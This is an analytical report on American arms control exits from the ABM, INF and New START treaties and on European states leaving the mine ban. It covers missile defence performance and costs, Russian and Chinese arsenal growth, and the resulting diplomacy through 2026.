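On the day the ABM Treaty exit took effect, Bush (2002) said in *Statement on Formal Withdrawal From the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty* that the United States would deploy "effective defenses against limited missile attacks" as soon as possible, to protect itself from terrorists and rogue states. The purpose of the INF exit is harder to identify because officials gave two aims. They wanted to stop Russia from benefiting from its violation, and they wanted land-based missiles like China's.

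### The interceptors in Alaska and California

In December 2002 Bush ordered the Pentagon to have a first missile defence working by 2004, and crews lowered the first interceptor into its silo at Fort Greely, Alaska, in July 2004. The United States reached 44 interceptors in 2017, with 40 at Fort Greely and four at Vandenberg in California, and the Heritage Foundation's *2026 Index of U.S. Military Strength* (2026) still lists 44. The ABM Treaty had allowed more than twice as many interceptors, but not at these sites.

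Satellites detect an enemy launch within a minute, and radars then follow the missile. An interceptor carries a "kill vehicle" into space, which steers into the warhead's path and destroys the warhead by collision. It is hard to tell the warhead from a decoy because space has no air to slow a light object more than a heavy one, so a balloon released with a warhead travels alongside it. The kill vehicle's own sensor detects the objects only about a minute before impact, and shows them as points of light until the last few seconds.

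The American Physical Society's study *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) puts the system's expected cost at about $90 billion, including some $18 billion for a replacement interceptor that is not yet in service. Spending on all missile defence, including systems that protect troops and allies from shorter-range missiles, totalled more than $194 billion between 2002 and 2022, according to figures from Congress's auditors reported in HSToday.

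In 20 tests since 1999, the interceptors destroyed their targets 11 times. The record has improved, and all four tests between 2014 and 2023 were hits. But the tests were easier than a real attack would be. Only two used targets that imitated the warheads of intercontinental missiles. The crews knew roughly when the target would come, and in every successful test the sun lit it brightly against a dark background. When the testers added decoys, they made them much brighter or dimmer than the warhead and programmed the interceptor to use that difference to tell them apart. As of 2021, no test had included the more complex decoys that the Pentagon's testing office wants.

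Because a single interceptor may miss, the physicists expect commanders to fire four or five at each object that might be a warhead. Forty-four interceptors would then cover eight to eleven objects. If each interceptor has a 55 per cent chance of hitting, as in the tests, and misses are independent, four shots stop one warhead 96 per cent of the time. That is close to the 97 per cent that President Trump claimed for American defences in October 2017. Against ten warheads, four shots each would use 40 interceptors and stop all ten about 66 per cent of the time. If each missile also released one convincing decoy, the defence would face 20 objects and need 80 to 100 interceptors. The assumption of independence favours the defence, because a design fault or a good decoy would make several shots miss together.

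The physicists conclude that the system cannot be relied on against more than the simplest attacks by a few unsophisticated missiles, and that this will probably remain true for 15 years. One of the study's co-chairs works with the Union of Concerned Scientists, which opposed leaving the treaty, so readers might suspect bias. Breaking Defense (2022) reports that when the first edition came out, officials of the Missile Defense Agency, which runs the programme, disputed it and cited the Pentagon testing office's latest report. But in 2024 that office judged that the system could defend the country against a small number of missiles with simple countermeasures. The two sides differ mainly over whether North Korea's missiles would be so few and their countermeasures so simple.

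Some of the programme's problems came from the rush to deploy after the withdrawal. To meet the 2004 deadline, the government exempted the programme from the usual rule that a weapon must pass its tests before the Pentagon buys it. The agency put most of the interceptors in their silos before any of the same design had hit a target. It has since made seven major attempts to fix the kill vehicle, and it cancelled the last in 2019 after its cost had tripled.

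Its replacement, the Next Generation Interceptor, will carry several kill vehicles instead of one. The agency planned to field it from 2028, a schedule that GAO, the congressional audit office, called optimistic in 2024. Problems with the rocket motor have since delayed it by 18 months (Novelly, 2026, *ICBM killer passes two key tests ahead of design review, Lockheed says*). The Pentagon expects to pay $18 billion over the programme's lifetime for 31 interceptors, or more than half a billion dollars each. Ten of them are for tests.

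None of the weapons that Bush wanted for hitting missiles soon after launch is in service. The airborne laser shot down a short-range missile in a 2010 test, but the Pentagon cancelled it the following year. Leaving the ABM Treaty did make possible a sea-based test in November 2020, when an American destroyer shot down an intercontinental-range target. However, the Biden administration's 2022 Missile Defense Review did not include plans to use such ships to defend the American mainland.

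### The missiles the defence was for

Events turned out differently in the three states that American officials worried about in 2001. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 and found no weapons of mass destruction there. Iran built many missiles that could reach its neighbours and launched satellites, which requires much of the same technology as an intercontinental missile, but by early 2025 it had neither an intercontinental missile nor a nuclear weapon. The Defense Intelligence Agency estimated that year that Iran could have 60 intercontinental missiles by 2035 if it decided to build them. American agencies had previously expected Iran to have one by 2015, 20 years before the date in the new estimate.

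North Korea developed the weapons American officials had feared, but later than they expected. It tested a nuclear device in October 2006 and its first intercontinental missile on 4 July 2017. Since 2023 it has also tested solid-fuel intercontinental missiles, which crews can launch at shorter notice. In 2025 a US intelligence agency concluded that North Korea's missiles could reach the entire American mainland, and estimated that it had ten or fewer intercontinental missiles, according to Korea Daily's *North Korea could possess 50 ICBMs by 2035, U.S. intelligence warns*. The Heritage Foundation's *North Korea* argues that North Korea's weapons programmes suggest it is building an arsenal for fighting a nuclear war as well as for deterring one.

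Supporters of the exit can therefore fairly say that the defence was in place 13 years before the threat. The programme's slow progress strengthens their point. The United States first hit a target of intercontinental range on 30 May 2017, five weeks before North Korea first tested an intercontinental missile. If the United States had stayed in the treaty until 2012, it might not have hit such a target before North Korea's test.

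The critics also have a good reply. The 15 years between the exit and the North Korean test were long enough to develop an interceptor properly, and the government spent the first two rushing to deploy prototypes. By the standard Bush set in 2002, the exit has produced a defence that might stop one or a few simple missiles. Against ten missiles, about as many as North Korea had in 2025, even the generous calculation above gives a one-in-three chance that a warhead gets through. Against 50, the present interceptors would run out.

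### Russia's new weapons and China's silos

Opponents of the American withdrawal had warned that it would start an arms race. Vladimir Putin seemed to prove them right on 1 March 2018, when he presented a set of new weapons in his annual address and described them as Russia's answer to the withdrawal and the defences that followed.

| Weapon | How it could avoid American interceptors | Progress |
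|---|---|---|
| Sarmat, a heavy intercontinental missile | Carries many warheads and can approach over the South Pole | Flew successfully in 2022; a test in 2024 destroyed its silo |
| Avangard, a glider launched by a missile | Manoeuvres in the upper atmosphere, too low for interceptors that work in space | In service since December 2019 |
| Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile | Flies low, by any route | Russia announced a 14,000 km flight in October 2025 |
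| Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo | Travels under water | Russia announced a test in October 2025 |
| Kinzhal, an air-launched ballistic missile | Manoeuvres in flight, but is too short-ranged to matter to the Alaskan site | Used in Ukraine since 2022 |

The designs support Putin's account. A missile that attacks over the South Pole is needed only if the defences face north. Billingslea, President Trump's former arms control envoy, dismisses Burevestnik and Poseidon as "Dr. Strangelove experiments" in his Senate testimony, *Arms Race 2.0*. They would add little to an arsenal that can already destroy the United States, so they are easier to explain as insurance against a much better defence than the existing one.

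There are reasons to doubt Putin's account. Russia had about 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, and 44 interceptors might have stopped ten of them. Soviet engineers began work on a glider like Avangard in the 1980s, while the ABM Treaty was in force, in response to President Reagan's plan for a missile shield. The prospect of an American defence was therefore enough to start such a project even under the treaty. Putin also gave the speech 17 days before a presidential election. Russia would probably have built some of these weapons without the American exit, though perhaps with less money. Sarmat has the closest connection to the exit, because it would have been banned by START II, which Russia abandoned the day after the United States left the ABM Treaty.

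China's build-up is larger and more important. Billingslea counts three new missile fields and about 400 silos, and China's warheads have more than doubled since 2019. American interceptors matter more to China than to Russia. In 2019 the Pentagon estimated that China had 90 intercontinental missiles. If an American first strike destroyed nine-tenths of them, China would have nine left to retaliate with, and 44 interceptors could engage about that many. If Russia's force lost the same share, it would still have more than 150 warheads.

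By this reasoning, though, China should have reacted earlier. It was most exposed in 2004, when it had about 20 missiles that could reach the American mainland, and it kept its force small for another 15 years. As late as December 2019, Baklitskiy saw no evidence that China would double its nuclear stockpile within ten years (*What the End of the INF Treaty Means for China*, 2019), but China doubled it in about four. He did list American missile defence among China's concerns, along with more precise American weapons and better reconnaissance. Relations with Washington had also become openly hostile, and China could by then afford a bigger arsenal.

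Missile defence was probably one of several influences on China's arsenal, and its effect is clearer in the kinds of weapons China chose than in their number. In 2021 China tested a weapon that travelled partway round the world in orbit before gliding down. It could approach the United States from the south, where American radars are weakest. Billingslea emphasises that it could also be used for a surprise attack on American leaders, a capability a government might want even if its enemy had no interceptors.

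The American Physical Society's panel found that a missile defence gives decisive protection against nuclear missiles only when it is nearly perfect, but rivals start responding to it immediately. Rivals also have to plan for what the defence might become, since a new missile force takes a decade or more to build. After the United States left the ABM Treaty, no treaty capped the growth of its system, and in 2016 Congress removed the word "limited" from the law that defined the system's purpose.

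### From rogue states to Russia and China

In January 2025, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to plan a shield against attacks by any adversary. The plan, now called Golden Dome, includes interceptors in orbit, which the ABM Treaty banned. The Pentagon's 2026 strategy refers to defeating "large missile barrages", according to SpaceWar. Billingslea supports the plan as a way to deter and defeat coercive attacks by Russia and China, by which he means smaller strikes intended to frighten the United States into backing down.

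The Pentagon expects Golden Dome to cost about $185 billion. In May 2026 the Congressional Budget Office estimated that a system that does what Trump's order describes would cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years. The largest item, at $743 billion, is a fleet of 7,800 armed satellites. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years, CBO Says* sets out the estimate's assumptions.

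The satellites cost so much partly because each would last only five years. Keeping 7,800 in orbit for 20 years means buying about 31,200 at $22 million each, or roughly $690 billion. Together, the 7,800 could engage only about ten missiles launched at once (see also The War Zone, *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost*). This is because a rocket's engines burn for only three to five minutes, and at any moment nearly all the satellites are over other parts of the world.

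The estimate drops to $448 billion without the satellites, according to Defense One (2026), but the system would then not meet the terms of Trump's order. The programme's director, General Michael Guetlein, disputes the budget office's assumptions. He has said he will not produce the space interceptors if they prove unaffordable. The full system in the estimate could handle an attack by North Korea or a small attack by Russia or China, but a full-scale attack by Russia or China would overwhelm it.

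Congress has not decided how much of this it will pay for. *Senators question Golden Dome feasibility* (Novelly, 2026) reports that the money so far has come through budget bills that the Republican majority can pass alone. At a hearing on 29 September 2026, Senator Angus King said nationwide coverage appeared to be "not in the cards" and asked who would and would not be protected.

Russia refused Clinton's Alaskan site because it feared the system would expand, and the plan makes that fear more credible, whatever the United States ends up building. The number of interceptors has stayed small, but the stated purpose of the defence has grown, so a future treaty partner would have reason to doubt a promise that a small system will stay limited.

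### American missiles in Asia after the INF Treaty

In August 2019, the month the INF Treaty ended, Defence Secretary Mark Esper said he wanted missiles in Asia within months. Baklitskiy saw that month's test of a land-based Tomahawk as more a political gesture than proof of a working weapon. He expected deployment to take years, and it took four years and eight months.

The army took the quickest route, which was to adapt navy equipment. Its Typhon system puts the navy's launch tubes on a trailer and fires two existing naval missiles, the SM-6, which can hit aircraft and ships, and the Tomahawk. A battery has four launchers with four missiles each. The army sent one battery to the northern Philippines for an exercise in April 2024 and left it there afterward. From there a Tomahawk can reach the Chinese coast opposite Taiwan. In February 2026, Gomez reported in *US to send more missile launchers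 to the Philippines despite China’s alarm* that more launchers would follow.

The US Army brought the Typhon missile system to Japan for training in September 2025, and China protested, according to *China bristles at US Army’s Typhon missile launcher in Japan* (Chavez, 2025). The system left that autumn. In June 2026, *Jaga-jaga Ancaman Negara Ini, AS Pasang Sistem Rudal Typhon di Jepang* (CNN Indonesia, 2026) reported that it would return to a Japanese base, and it was at Kanoya, in southern Japan, for exercises that ended on 24 September.

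This time the US Typhon missile system was to stay in Japan. Japanese officials announced that the Americans would store it at Kadena Air Base on Okinawa from mid-October, according to Xinhua's *Town in Japan's Okinawa protests planned storage of U.S. Typhon missile system* (2026). The officials gave no end date, and the mayor of Kadena, Hiroshi Toyama, feared that storage would become a permanent deployment. A Tomahawk fired from Kadena could reach mainland China, according to DeCamp's *Okinawa Town Strongly Protests Deployment of US Typhon Missile Launcher* (2026).

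Even with a full battery in each country, the United States would have only 32 of these missiles ready to fire. It has few other ground-launched weapons. The army's Long-Range Hypersonic Weapon, which can fly about 2,800 km and is much faster than a Tomahawk, missed its planned date of 2023. Unclear manufacturing standards have delayed its second battery by at least another six months, according to Inkstick, an American magazine on security policy. The Precision Strike Missile, a shorter-range ballistic missile first delivered in 2023, has a range just over the old 500 km limit. The United States has deployed nothing that matches China's medium-range ballistic missiles in both number and speed.

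Finding countries to host the missiles was as slow as building them. In August 2019 Australia and South Korea said they had no plans to take any, and the Philippine president, Rodrigo Duterte, ruled them out. South Korea has still not taken any. Australia let the US Army fire a Typhon missile on its territory during a 2025 exercise but has not accepted a permanent deployment. Duterte's successor, Ferdinand Marcos Jr, took office in 2022 and renewed closer ties with the United States as Chinese ships harassed Philippine ones in the South China Sea. The Philippines is the only country where the launchers have stayed since 2024, and China's behaviour did at least as much as American persuasion to bring that about.

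Japan, meanwhile, stationed its own missile, the Type-25, at Camp Kengun in the south-west in March 2026. The missile has a range of about 1,000 km, according to The Straits Times' *Japan deploys long-range missile launcher during major drill with US* (2026), which also reported the deployment. It can reach parts of mainland China. Japan was never a party to the INF Treaty, so it could have built this missile at any time, and an American government that wanted land-based missiles near China could have encouraged its allies to build them without leaving the treaty.

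### China's missiles since 2019

The Chinese force that American officials complained about in 2018 was already large. The Pentagon's annual reports show how it changed over the next five years.

| Class | Launchers, 2019 report | Missiles, 2019 report | Launchers, 2024 report | Missiles, 2024 report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-range ballistic | 250 | 750 to 1,500 | 300 | 900 |
| Medium-range ballistic | 150 | 150 to 450 | 300 | 1,300 |
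| Intermediate-range ballistic | 80 | 80 to 160 | 250 | 500 |
| Ground-launched cruise | 90 | 270 to 540 | 150 | 400 |
| Total | 570 | 1,250 to 2,650 | 1,000 | 3,100 |

The growth is in missiles that reach beyond Taiwan. China had at most 610 medium- and intermediate-range ballistic missiles according to the first report and about 1,800 according to the second. The number of short-range missiles, which are useful mainly against Taiwan, stayed within the earlier estimate.

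The INF exit probably did not cause this increase. China was already building the DF-26 in quantity before Trump announced the withdrawal, and most of the increase came before any American launcher arrived in Asia. But the exit did not slow the increase or bring China into negotiations on these missiles, as some supporters had hoped. Baklitskiy had doubted in 2019 that it would lead to negotiations, because the allies were reluctant and the United States was trying to reverse a shift in the whole military balance rather than trade away one type of missile. The gap that Admiral Harris described to the Senate in 2017 is wider now, although the American total is no longer zero.

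### Russia's moratorium and the Oreshnik

After the treaty ended, Putin offered not to deploy intermediate-range missiles in any region until American ones appeared there. NATO governments rejected the offer because Russia had already deployed the 9M729, though Russia denied that this missile had intermediate range. In June 2024 Putin said Russia should start producing intermediate-range missiles, citing American launchers in the Philippines and at an exercise in Denmark. The next month the United States and Germany announced plans to deploy American missiles in Germany from 2026.

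On 21 November 2024 Russia fired a new ballistic missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. The missile released six warheads, apparently without explosives. The Pentagon said Russia had based it on the RS-26, a missile Russia had tested while the treaty was in force. On 4 August 2025 Russia's foreign ministry said the country no longer considered itself bound by its moratorium. In December 2025 Belarus announced that it was hosting the Oreshnik, which puts most of Europe within range.

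Russia's account of the order of events is partly right. American launchers reached the Philippines seven months before the Oreshnik strike. But the United States had no missiles of this kind permanently stationed in Europe when Russia ended the moratorium, while Russia's 9M729 had been there for years. Ukraine's foreign minister said in October 2025 that Russia had been firing the 9M729 at his country and that one had flown more than 1,200 km, well over the 480 km maximum range Russia claimed in 2019.

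The exit therefore achieved little against Russia. The United States gained the right to match a Russian missile that threatened Europe, but six years later it had not yet done so in Europe. Russia acquired a second missile in the banned range and no longer had to hide the first. It might have done both anyway, given how it had treated the treaty since 2008. But while the treaty lasted, Russia kept the first missile secret and its numbers fairly small.

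### How long each side took

| Event | Date | Time from the American exit |
|---|---|---|
| **ABM Treaty, exit in June 2002** | | |
| Russia abandons START II | June 2002 | 1 day |
| First interceptor in Alaska | July 2004 | 2 years |
| First hit on an intercontinental-range target | May 2017 | 15 years |
| North Korea's first intercontinental test | July 2017 | 15 years |
| Russia's Avangard enters service | December 2019 | 17½ years |
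| **INF Treaty, exit in August 2019** | | |
| Russia's 9M729 deployed | By early 2017 | At least 2 years before |
| Typhon in the Philippines | April 2024 | 4 years 8 months |
| Russia fires the Oreshnik | November 2024 | 5 years 3 months |

The United States took between two and 15 years to field a defence against North Korea, depending on whether an untested interceptor in a silo counts as one. Fifteen is the better figure, because no president could have relied on the early interceptors. Russia needed no new weapon to keep its deterrent, so it could respond formally the day after the American withdrawal and take longer over the rest of its response. Its first new weapon designed to get past the interceptors came two and a half years after the American test of 2017.

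After leaving the INF Treaty, the United States took nearly five years to put 16 missiles within reach of China, using Typhon, a new launcher for existing missiles. Russia was faster in the sense that mattered most to Europe, because it had already deployed a missile in violation of the treaty. Russia's Oreshnik came seven months after Typhon, but it was a new ballistic missile.

Work done before each exit explains most of these times. Typhon arrived sooner than the hypersonic weapon because its missiles and launch tubes already existed, and Russia could produce the Oreshnik quickly because it had tested a similar missile years earlier. The United States began the research the treaty permitted on a land-based missile only in late 2017. If it had started in 2013, when it first confronted Russia about the violation, and had asked allies then about hosting the missile, it could have shortened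 the wait without breaking the treaty. Russia would have noticed the research and might have taken it as proof that the Americans were planning to leave.

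## The end of New START and the exits from the mine ban, 2019 to 2026

The United States left the ABM and INF treaties by giving formal notice, but it let New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, expire in February 2026 without a replacement. China's arsenal was again among the reasons, and this time Washington also said that China had to be part of the next agreement.

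### What New START limited

New START limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed long-range missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not, according to the text in the *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026). It counted every warhead on a missile but only one per bomber. The treaty did not cover warheads in storage or short-range nuclear weapons, of which Russia has far more than the United States.

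New START did not restrict where either country could aim its weapons. The United States could therefore aim at China some of the 1,550 warheads it was allowed to deploy, and China's buildup made the limit a problem only if the United States came to need more than that. In the last count it published, from March 2023, the United States had 1,419 deployed warheads, 131 below the limit, and many more in storage.

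American senators foresaw the problem when they approved New START by 71 votes to 26 in December 2010. In a declaration printed in the Congressional Record's *Treaty with Russia on Measures for Further Reduction and Limitation* (2010), they said that if a country outside the treaty expanded its strategic arsenal enough to jeopardise America's supreme interests, the president should urgently consult the Senate on whether to stay in. They did not say how large the expansion would have to be.

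### How fast China's arsenal has grown

According to *China's Nuclear Buildup* (Zhang, 2026), China had about 290 warheads in 2019, most of them on missiles that could not reach the continental United States. It now has about 620, and since 2020 it has built some 320 silos for long-range missiles in three desert fields. The Pentagon's annual reports show a steeper rise because they started from a lower figure.

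| Pentagon report | Estimated warheads | Projection |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Low 200s | At least double within a decade |
| 2022 | More than 400 | About 1,500 by 2035 |
| 2023 | More than 500 | More than 1,000 by 2030 |
| 2024 | More than 600 | More than 1,000 by 2030 |
| 2025 | Low 600s | More than 1,000 by 2030 |

China has never published how many nuclear warheads it has. In *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) also estimate about 620, but they can reach the Pentagon's figure only by assigning up to 160 warheads to the new silos. They believe that China stores nearly all its warheads apart from its missiles, whereas the United States and Russia keep many of theirs ready to launch.

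The projections are less certain than the estimates. In 2023 the Pentagon stopped repeating its projection of 1,500 warheads, and in 2025 it reported that production had slowed. To reach 1,000 by the end of 2030, China would have to add about 85 warheads a year, after two years in which the estimates barely changed. It could do so by arming more of its silos. Kristensen and colleagues think it has enough plutonium and enriched uranium for roughly 1,000 warheads but would need to produce more material to build many more than that. They also note that an American intelligence study in 1984 projected more than 800 Chinese warheads by 1994, a number China still has not reached.

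Russia may be helping China expand its nuclear arsenal. In December 2022, while New START was in force, Russia's state nuclear company finished delivering the first fuel for a new Chinese reactor that could produce plutonium for weapons. China says the reactor is for civilian use. New START barred both parties from transferring their strategic weapons to third countries, but it did not cover reactor fuel.

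### The two-peer argument

On 6 February 2026, the day after New START expired, the American secretary of state, Marco Rubio, defended the decision not to keep its limits in an essay, *The Next Era of Nuclear Arms Control*. He argued that the United States could soon face two nuclear peers, and that this made treaties with Russia alone "obsolete". In a speech to the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva the same day, Thomas DiNanno, the under-secretary for arms control, called China's build-up "the crux of the problem" (DiNanno, 2026, *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation*).

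Calling China a "peer" exaggerates its strength. The United States has about 3,700 warheads and Russia about 4,300, according to Breaking Defense (2025), so even 1,500 Chinese warheads would be less than half the American total. But the argument can hold even if China has fewer warheads. American planners worry that Russia and China might act together, or that one might attack while the United States was fighting the other. A force just large enough to deter Russia could then be too small, because warheads used against Russia would no longer be available to deter China.

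The new silos make the problem worse if the United States plans to destroy Chinese missiles before China can launch them. If it aimed two warheads at each of the 320 silos in case one failed, it would use 640 warheads, or 41 per cent of the 1,550 that New START allowed. Planners would have to target all the silos even if China left many empty, because they could not be sure which ones held missiles.

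Critics reply that a country deters an attack with the warheads that would survive it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the United States has 600 warheads on submarines that no enemy can find, and that 200 surviving warheads are enough to deter any one country. Deterring both Russia and China then takes 400. If China doubles its arsenal, it can destroy more American silos and airfields, but the 600 warheads at sea survive and the United States still needs only 400. A second serious enemy therefore raises the number of surviving warheads the United States needs, but it does not have to match its enemies' combined total or add warheads every time they do.

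The two sides differ over what the weapons are for. The critics' calculation holds if the United States only has to threaten unacceptable retaliation. American planners also want to limit the damage an enemy could do, and to convince allies in Europe and Asia that the United States would risk a nuclear war for them. For those purposes, more enemy missiles do mean more targets. But China can respond. Zhang uses Chinese-language sources to argue that Beijing expanded its force mainly because it feared that an American first strike, backed by missile defences, would leave it unable to retaliate. If that is right, aiming more American warheads at China's silos gives it a reason to build more of them. Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, likewise warned in its *100 Days to Expiration of Last U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Limitation Treaty* that more warheads would bring an arms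 race without strengthening deterrence.

DiNanno's explanation was different: China had used American and Russian restraint as an opportunity to expand. The timing fits, since Zhang dates the decision on the size of the new force to military reforms in 2015 and 2016, when New START was in effect. But the missile defences that worried China were outside New START, and a larger American force would hardly have reassured China.

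The two-peer argument therefore gives the United States a reason to want more than 1,550 warheads in the 2030s, if China fills its silos and American planners still intend to target them. It is a much weaker reason for dropping the limit in 2026, when China's entire stockpile was less than half the limit and the United States had recently been below it.

### The 2020 talks, the extension and Russia's suspension

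By 2019 the Trump administration was suggesting that the treaty should lapse while the United States negotiated a new one with Russia and China, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2019). In June 2020 Marshall Billingslea, then Trump's arms control envoy, met Russian officials in Vienna. China had declined to come, and Billingslea posted a photograph of empty seats behind Chinese flags. The next month Fu Cong, a senior Chinese diplomat, said China would be happy to take part if the United States cut its arsenal to China's level, which he did not expect it to do.

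By October 2020 the Trump administration had stopped insisting that China join immediately. It offered Russia a one-year extension of New START if both countries froze all their warheads, including the short-range ones. Russia accepted a freeze in principle but not the verification the Americans wanted, and they had no agreement when Trump lost the November election. Joe Biden, who wanted to keep the treaty, took office on 20 January 2021. Six days later the two governments exchanged notes extending it for five years, according to the Russian Embassy in the USA. The treaty would otherwise have expired on 5 February.

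Russia was the next to raise the problem of non-parties. It halted American inspections in August 2022, and on 21 February 2023, a year into its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START. He said that before discussing a return, Russia needed to understand how to take into account the arsenals "of such NATO countries as France and the U.K." (The Moscow Times (2023)). He also wanted the United States to stop supporting Ukraine, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Suspends New START*. The Soviet Union had asked for compensation for the same two arsenals in 1972 and 1982, and had signed treaties without it. The war explains much more about why Putin acted in 2023 than British and French forces do, since those forces had not grown nearly as fast as China's.

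Russia promised to stay within the treaty's numerical limits. For the treaty's last three years, both sides said they respected those limits, but neither could inspect the other.

### How the treaty expired

On 22 September 2025 Putin offered to keep observing New START's ceilings for a year after the treaty ended, if the United States did the same (Liang (2025), in *Russia Proposes One-Year New START Extension*). Two weeks later Trump told a reporter that it sounded like a good idea, but his government never formally replied. On 4 February 2026, the day before the treaty expired, Rubio said it was "impossible" to have true arms control without China, according to Kimball (2026), in *The End of New START Requires A More Coherent Approach*.

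Trump had been more flexible in January, when he told the *New York Times* that China should be part of a new treaty but that he "would do a deal with Russia without the Chinese" (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*). American and Russian negotiators in Abu Dhabi reportedly discussed keeping to the limits informally for six months. A Russian spokesman confirmed those discussions, but American officials did not.

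Letting a treaty lapse is politically easier than withdrawing from it. To withdraw from New START, a president would have had to invoke its supreme-interests clause and give Russia the reasons in writing. Expiry required no action, and those who want to keep the limits now have to negotiate a new treaty and win the votes of two-thirds of the Senate. The motive for a lapse is also harder to identify, because officials who wanted more warheads, officials who wanted a better treaty and undecided officials could all support doing nothing.

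DiNanno was right that the two governments could not legally extend the treaty again, but they could still have promised to respect its ceilings. The United States and the Soviet Union did this in 1977, when their five-year freeze on missile launchers ran out and each announced it would keep to the freeze while they negotiated. Rubio objected that Russia had stopped implementing New START in 2023, so staying within it would have bound only the United States. His objection is fair about inspections but less fair about the ceilings, which Russia was offering to keep.

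Rubio and DiNanno also had complaints about Russia unrelated to China. DiNanno called Russia's lead in short-range nuclear weapons an "intolerable disadvantage" and pointed out that New START did not restrict Russia's nuclear-powered cruise missile or torpedo. China's arsenal was probably the main reason the administration did not take up Putin's offer, since a one-year pause would otherwise have had few drawbacks. But even if China had agreed to join a new treaty, the administration would still have wanted a different bargain with Russia.

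Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, told parliament on 11 February that Russia would respect New START's limits for as long as the United States did, but nobody can properly check whether either country is doing so. Lewis and Stein (2026), two American arms control specialists, point out in their podcast *(Just Like) New START is Over* that an informal promise has none of the treaty's definitions or inspections, so each side can decide what counts as a deployed warhead. They expected American submarines to start carrying more warheads. Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated New START for the United States, warned the Senate that if the Americans began a race to add warheads to missiles, Russia might be able to do it faster.

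### Why China will not join

China argues, as it did over the INF Treaty, that the countries with the largest arsenals must cut first. Its disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, replied to DiNanno that Russia and the United States had "special and primary responsibilities", and that China would not join disarmament negotiations at this stage. Beijing calls a three-way deal unfair and unrealistic, according to *Trump's Nuclear Deal has a Three-Body Problem* (Averre, 2026). China has instead proposed that nuclear-armed states promise not to use nuclear weapons first.

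The objection is self-serving, but it has substance. Consider the limits that a three-way treaty might set.

- A common ceiling of 1,550 deployed warheads would let China go on building for years, which is what the United States wants to prevent.
- A freeze would fix China at about a sixth of the American stockpile.
- A ratio somewhere in between would resemble the naval treaties of the 1920s, which gave Japan a smaller fleet than Britain or the United States, and which Japan left once it felt strong enough.

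Inspections are also riskier for a country with few weapons. An inspector who learns where 50 missiles are hidden has located half of an arsenal of 100, but only 5 percent of an arsenal of 1,000.

A large American cut might change China's position. On the morning of the Shenzhen meeting in November, Trump told Fox News that China had responded to a request to stop building by asking whether he would reduce the American arsenal by 2,000 weapons. That would leave the United States with about 1,700, still more than two and a half times China's total. Trump called the cut "a hard thing" to do. No American government has publicly offered China a cut on that scale, or limits on Golden Dome, which China and Russia have jointly condemned.

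Adding China would also bring back Russia's demand to include others. Evgeny Buzhinsky, a retired Russian general who once headed the defence ministry's treaty department, told Averre that if China joined, then Britain, France, India and Pakistan should too. He said each country has its own list of states to deter. Russia's includes Britain and France, and China's includes India, which in turn has to think about Pakistan. A treaty that addressed every party's worries about outsiders might therefore need at least seven members.

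### Shenzhen and the results of insisting on China

Trump again called for three-way negotiations at a summit with Xi Jinping on 24 September 2026, according to the White House, but the Chinese account of the meeting did not mention them. The Arms Control Association's *Trump, Xi, Putin Failing to Tackle the Nuclear Threat* (2026) reports that mid-level American and Chinese officials were meanwhile talking quietly on the sidelines of other meetings about nuclear testing and the size of China's force.

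On 19 November Xi hosted Trump and Putin in Shenzhen, the first meeting of its kind. They announced that their countries would "conduct a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the proliferation of nuclear weapons". They set no limits and named no steps towards any, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). Xi's published statement left out China's usual condition that the United States and Russia must make deep cuts first. The omission may hint at flexibility, or it may just have been a courtesy to his guests.

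Supporters of Rubio's approach can point out that China had avoided such talks for years. It held one round with the United States in November 2023, then refused another because of American arms sales to Taiwan. Gottemoeller told Averre before the meeting that a commitment by Xi to work with the other two on nuclear stability would be a very positive step, even if it included no numbers. Kimball was much less impressed, noting in the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) that the three countries, with Britain and France, have had a nuclear dialogue since 2010 without tangible results on arms control.

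Ten months after New START expired, the demand to include China has ended binding limits on Russia and the United States without producing any on China, and no negotiations on limits are under way. Some of this would have happened anyway, because the treaty had to end in 2026 and the war in Ukraine made a successor unlikely. But the United States could have accepted Putin's offer and pressed China at the same time, since the offer ran for only a year and did not restrict talks with other countries. The United States might be better off if the freedom to deploy more warheads eventually persuades China to negotiate, but Zhang's account suggests that China is more likely to build up its arsenal.

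### The exits from the mine ban

While New START was running out, five European countries left the 1997 mine ban treaty because of Russia, which had never joined. The treaty prohibits anti-personnel mines, which explode when a person steps on or comes near them. More than 160 countries had joined it, but China and the United States, like Russia, never did.

| Country | Joined | Gave notice | Left |
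|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia | 2004 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Latvia | 2005 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Lithuania | 2003 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | 2012 | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | 2012 | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 |

The defence ministers of Poland and the three Baltic states recommended leaving the mine ban in a joint statement on 18 March 2025. They said that military threats to the NATO members bordering Russia and Belarus had significantly increased, and that their forces needed more freedom to choose weapons for defending the alliance's eastern flank. Two weeks later, Finland announced that it also planned to leave. Its commanders had watched Russia attack with large numbers of infantry in Ukraine, and mines slow such attacks. None of the five countries accused another party of breaking the treaty.

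The five governments decided to leave the mine ban because Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. They feared the Russian army as a whole, and were not responding to a sudden increase in its mines. Russia already had the world's largest stockpile, more than 20 million mines, when Finland joined the treaty. The treaty still allowed the five countries to use anti-tank mines and explosives that a soldier sets off by hand, but they had too few troops to hold a long border against infantry with either.

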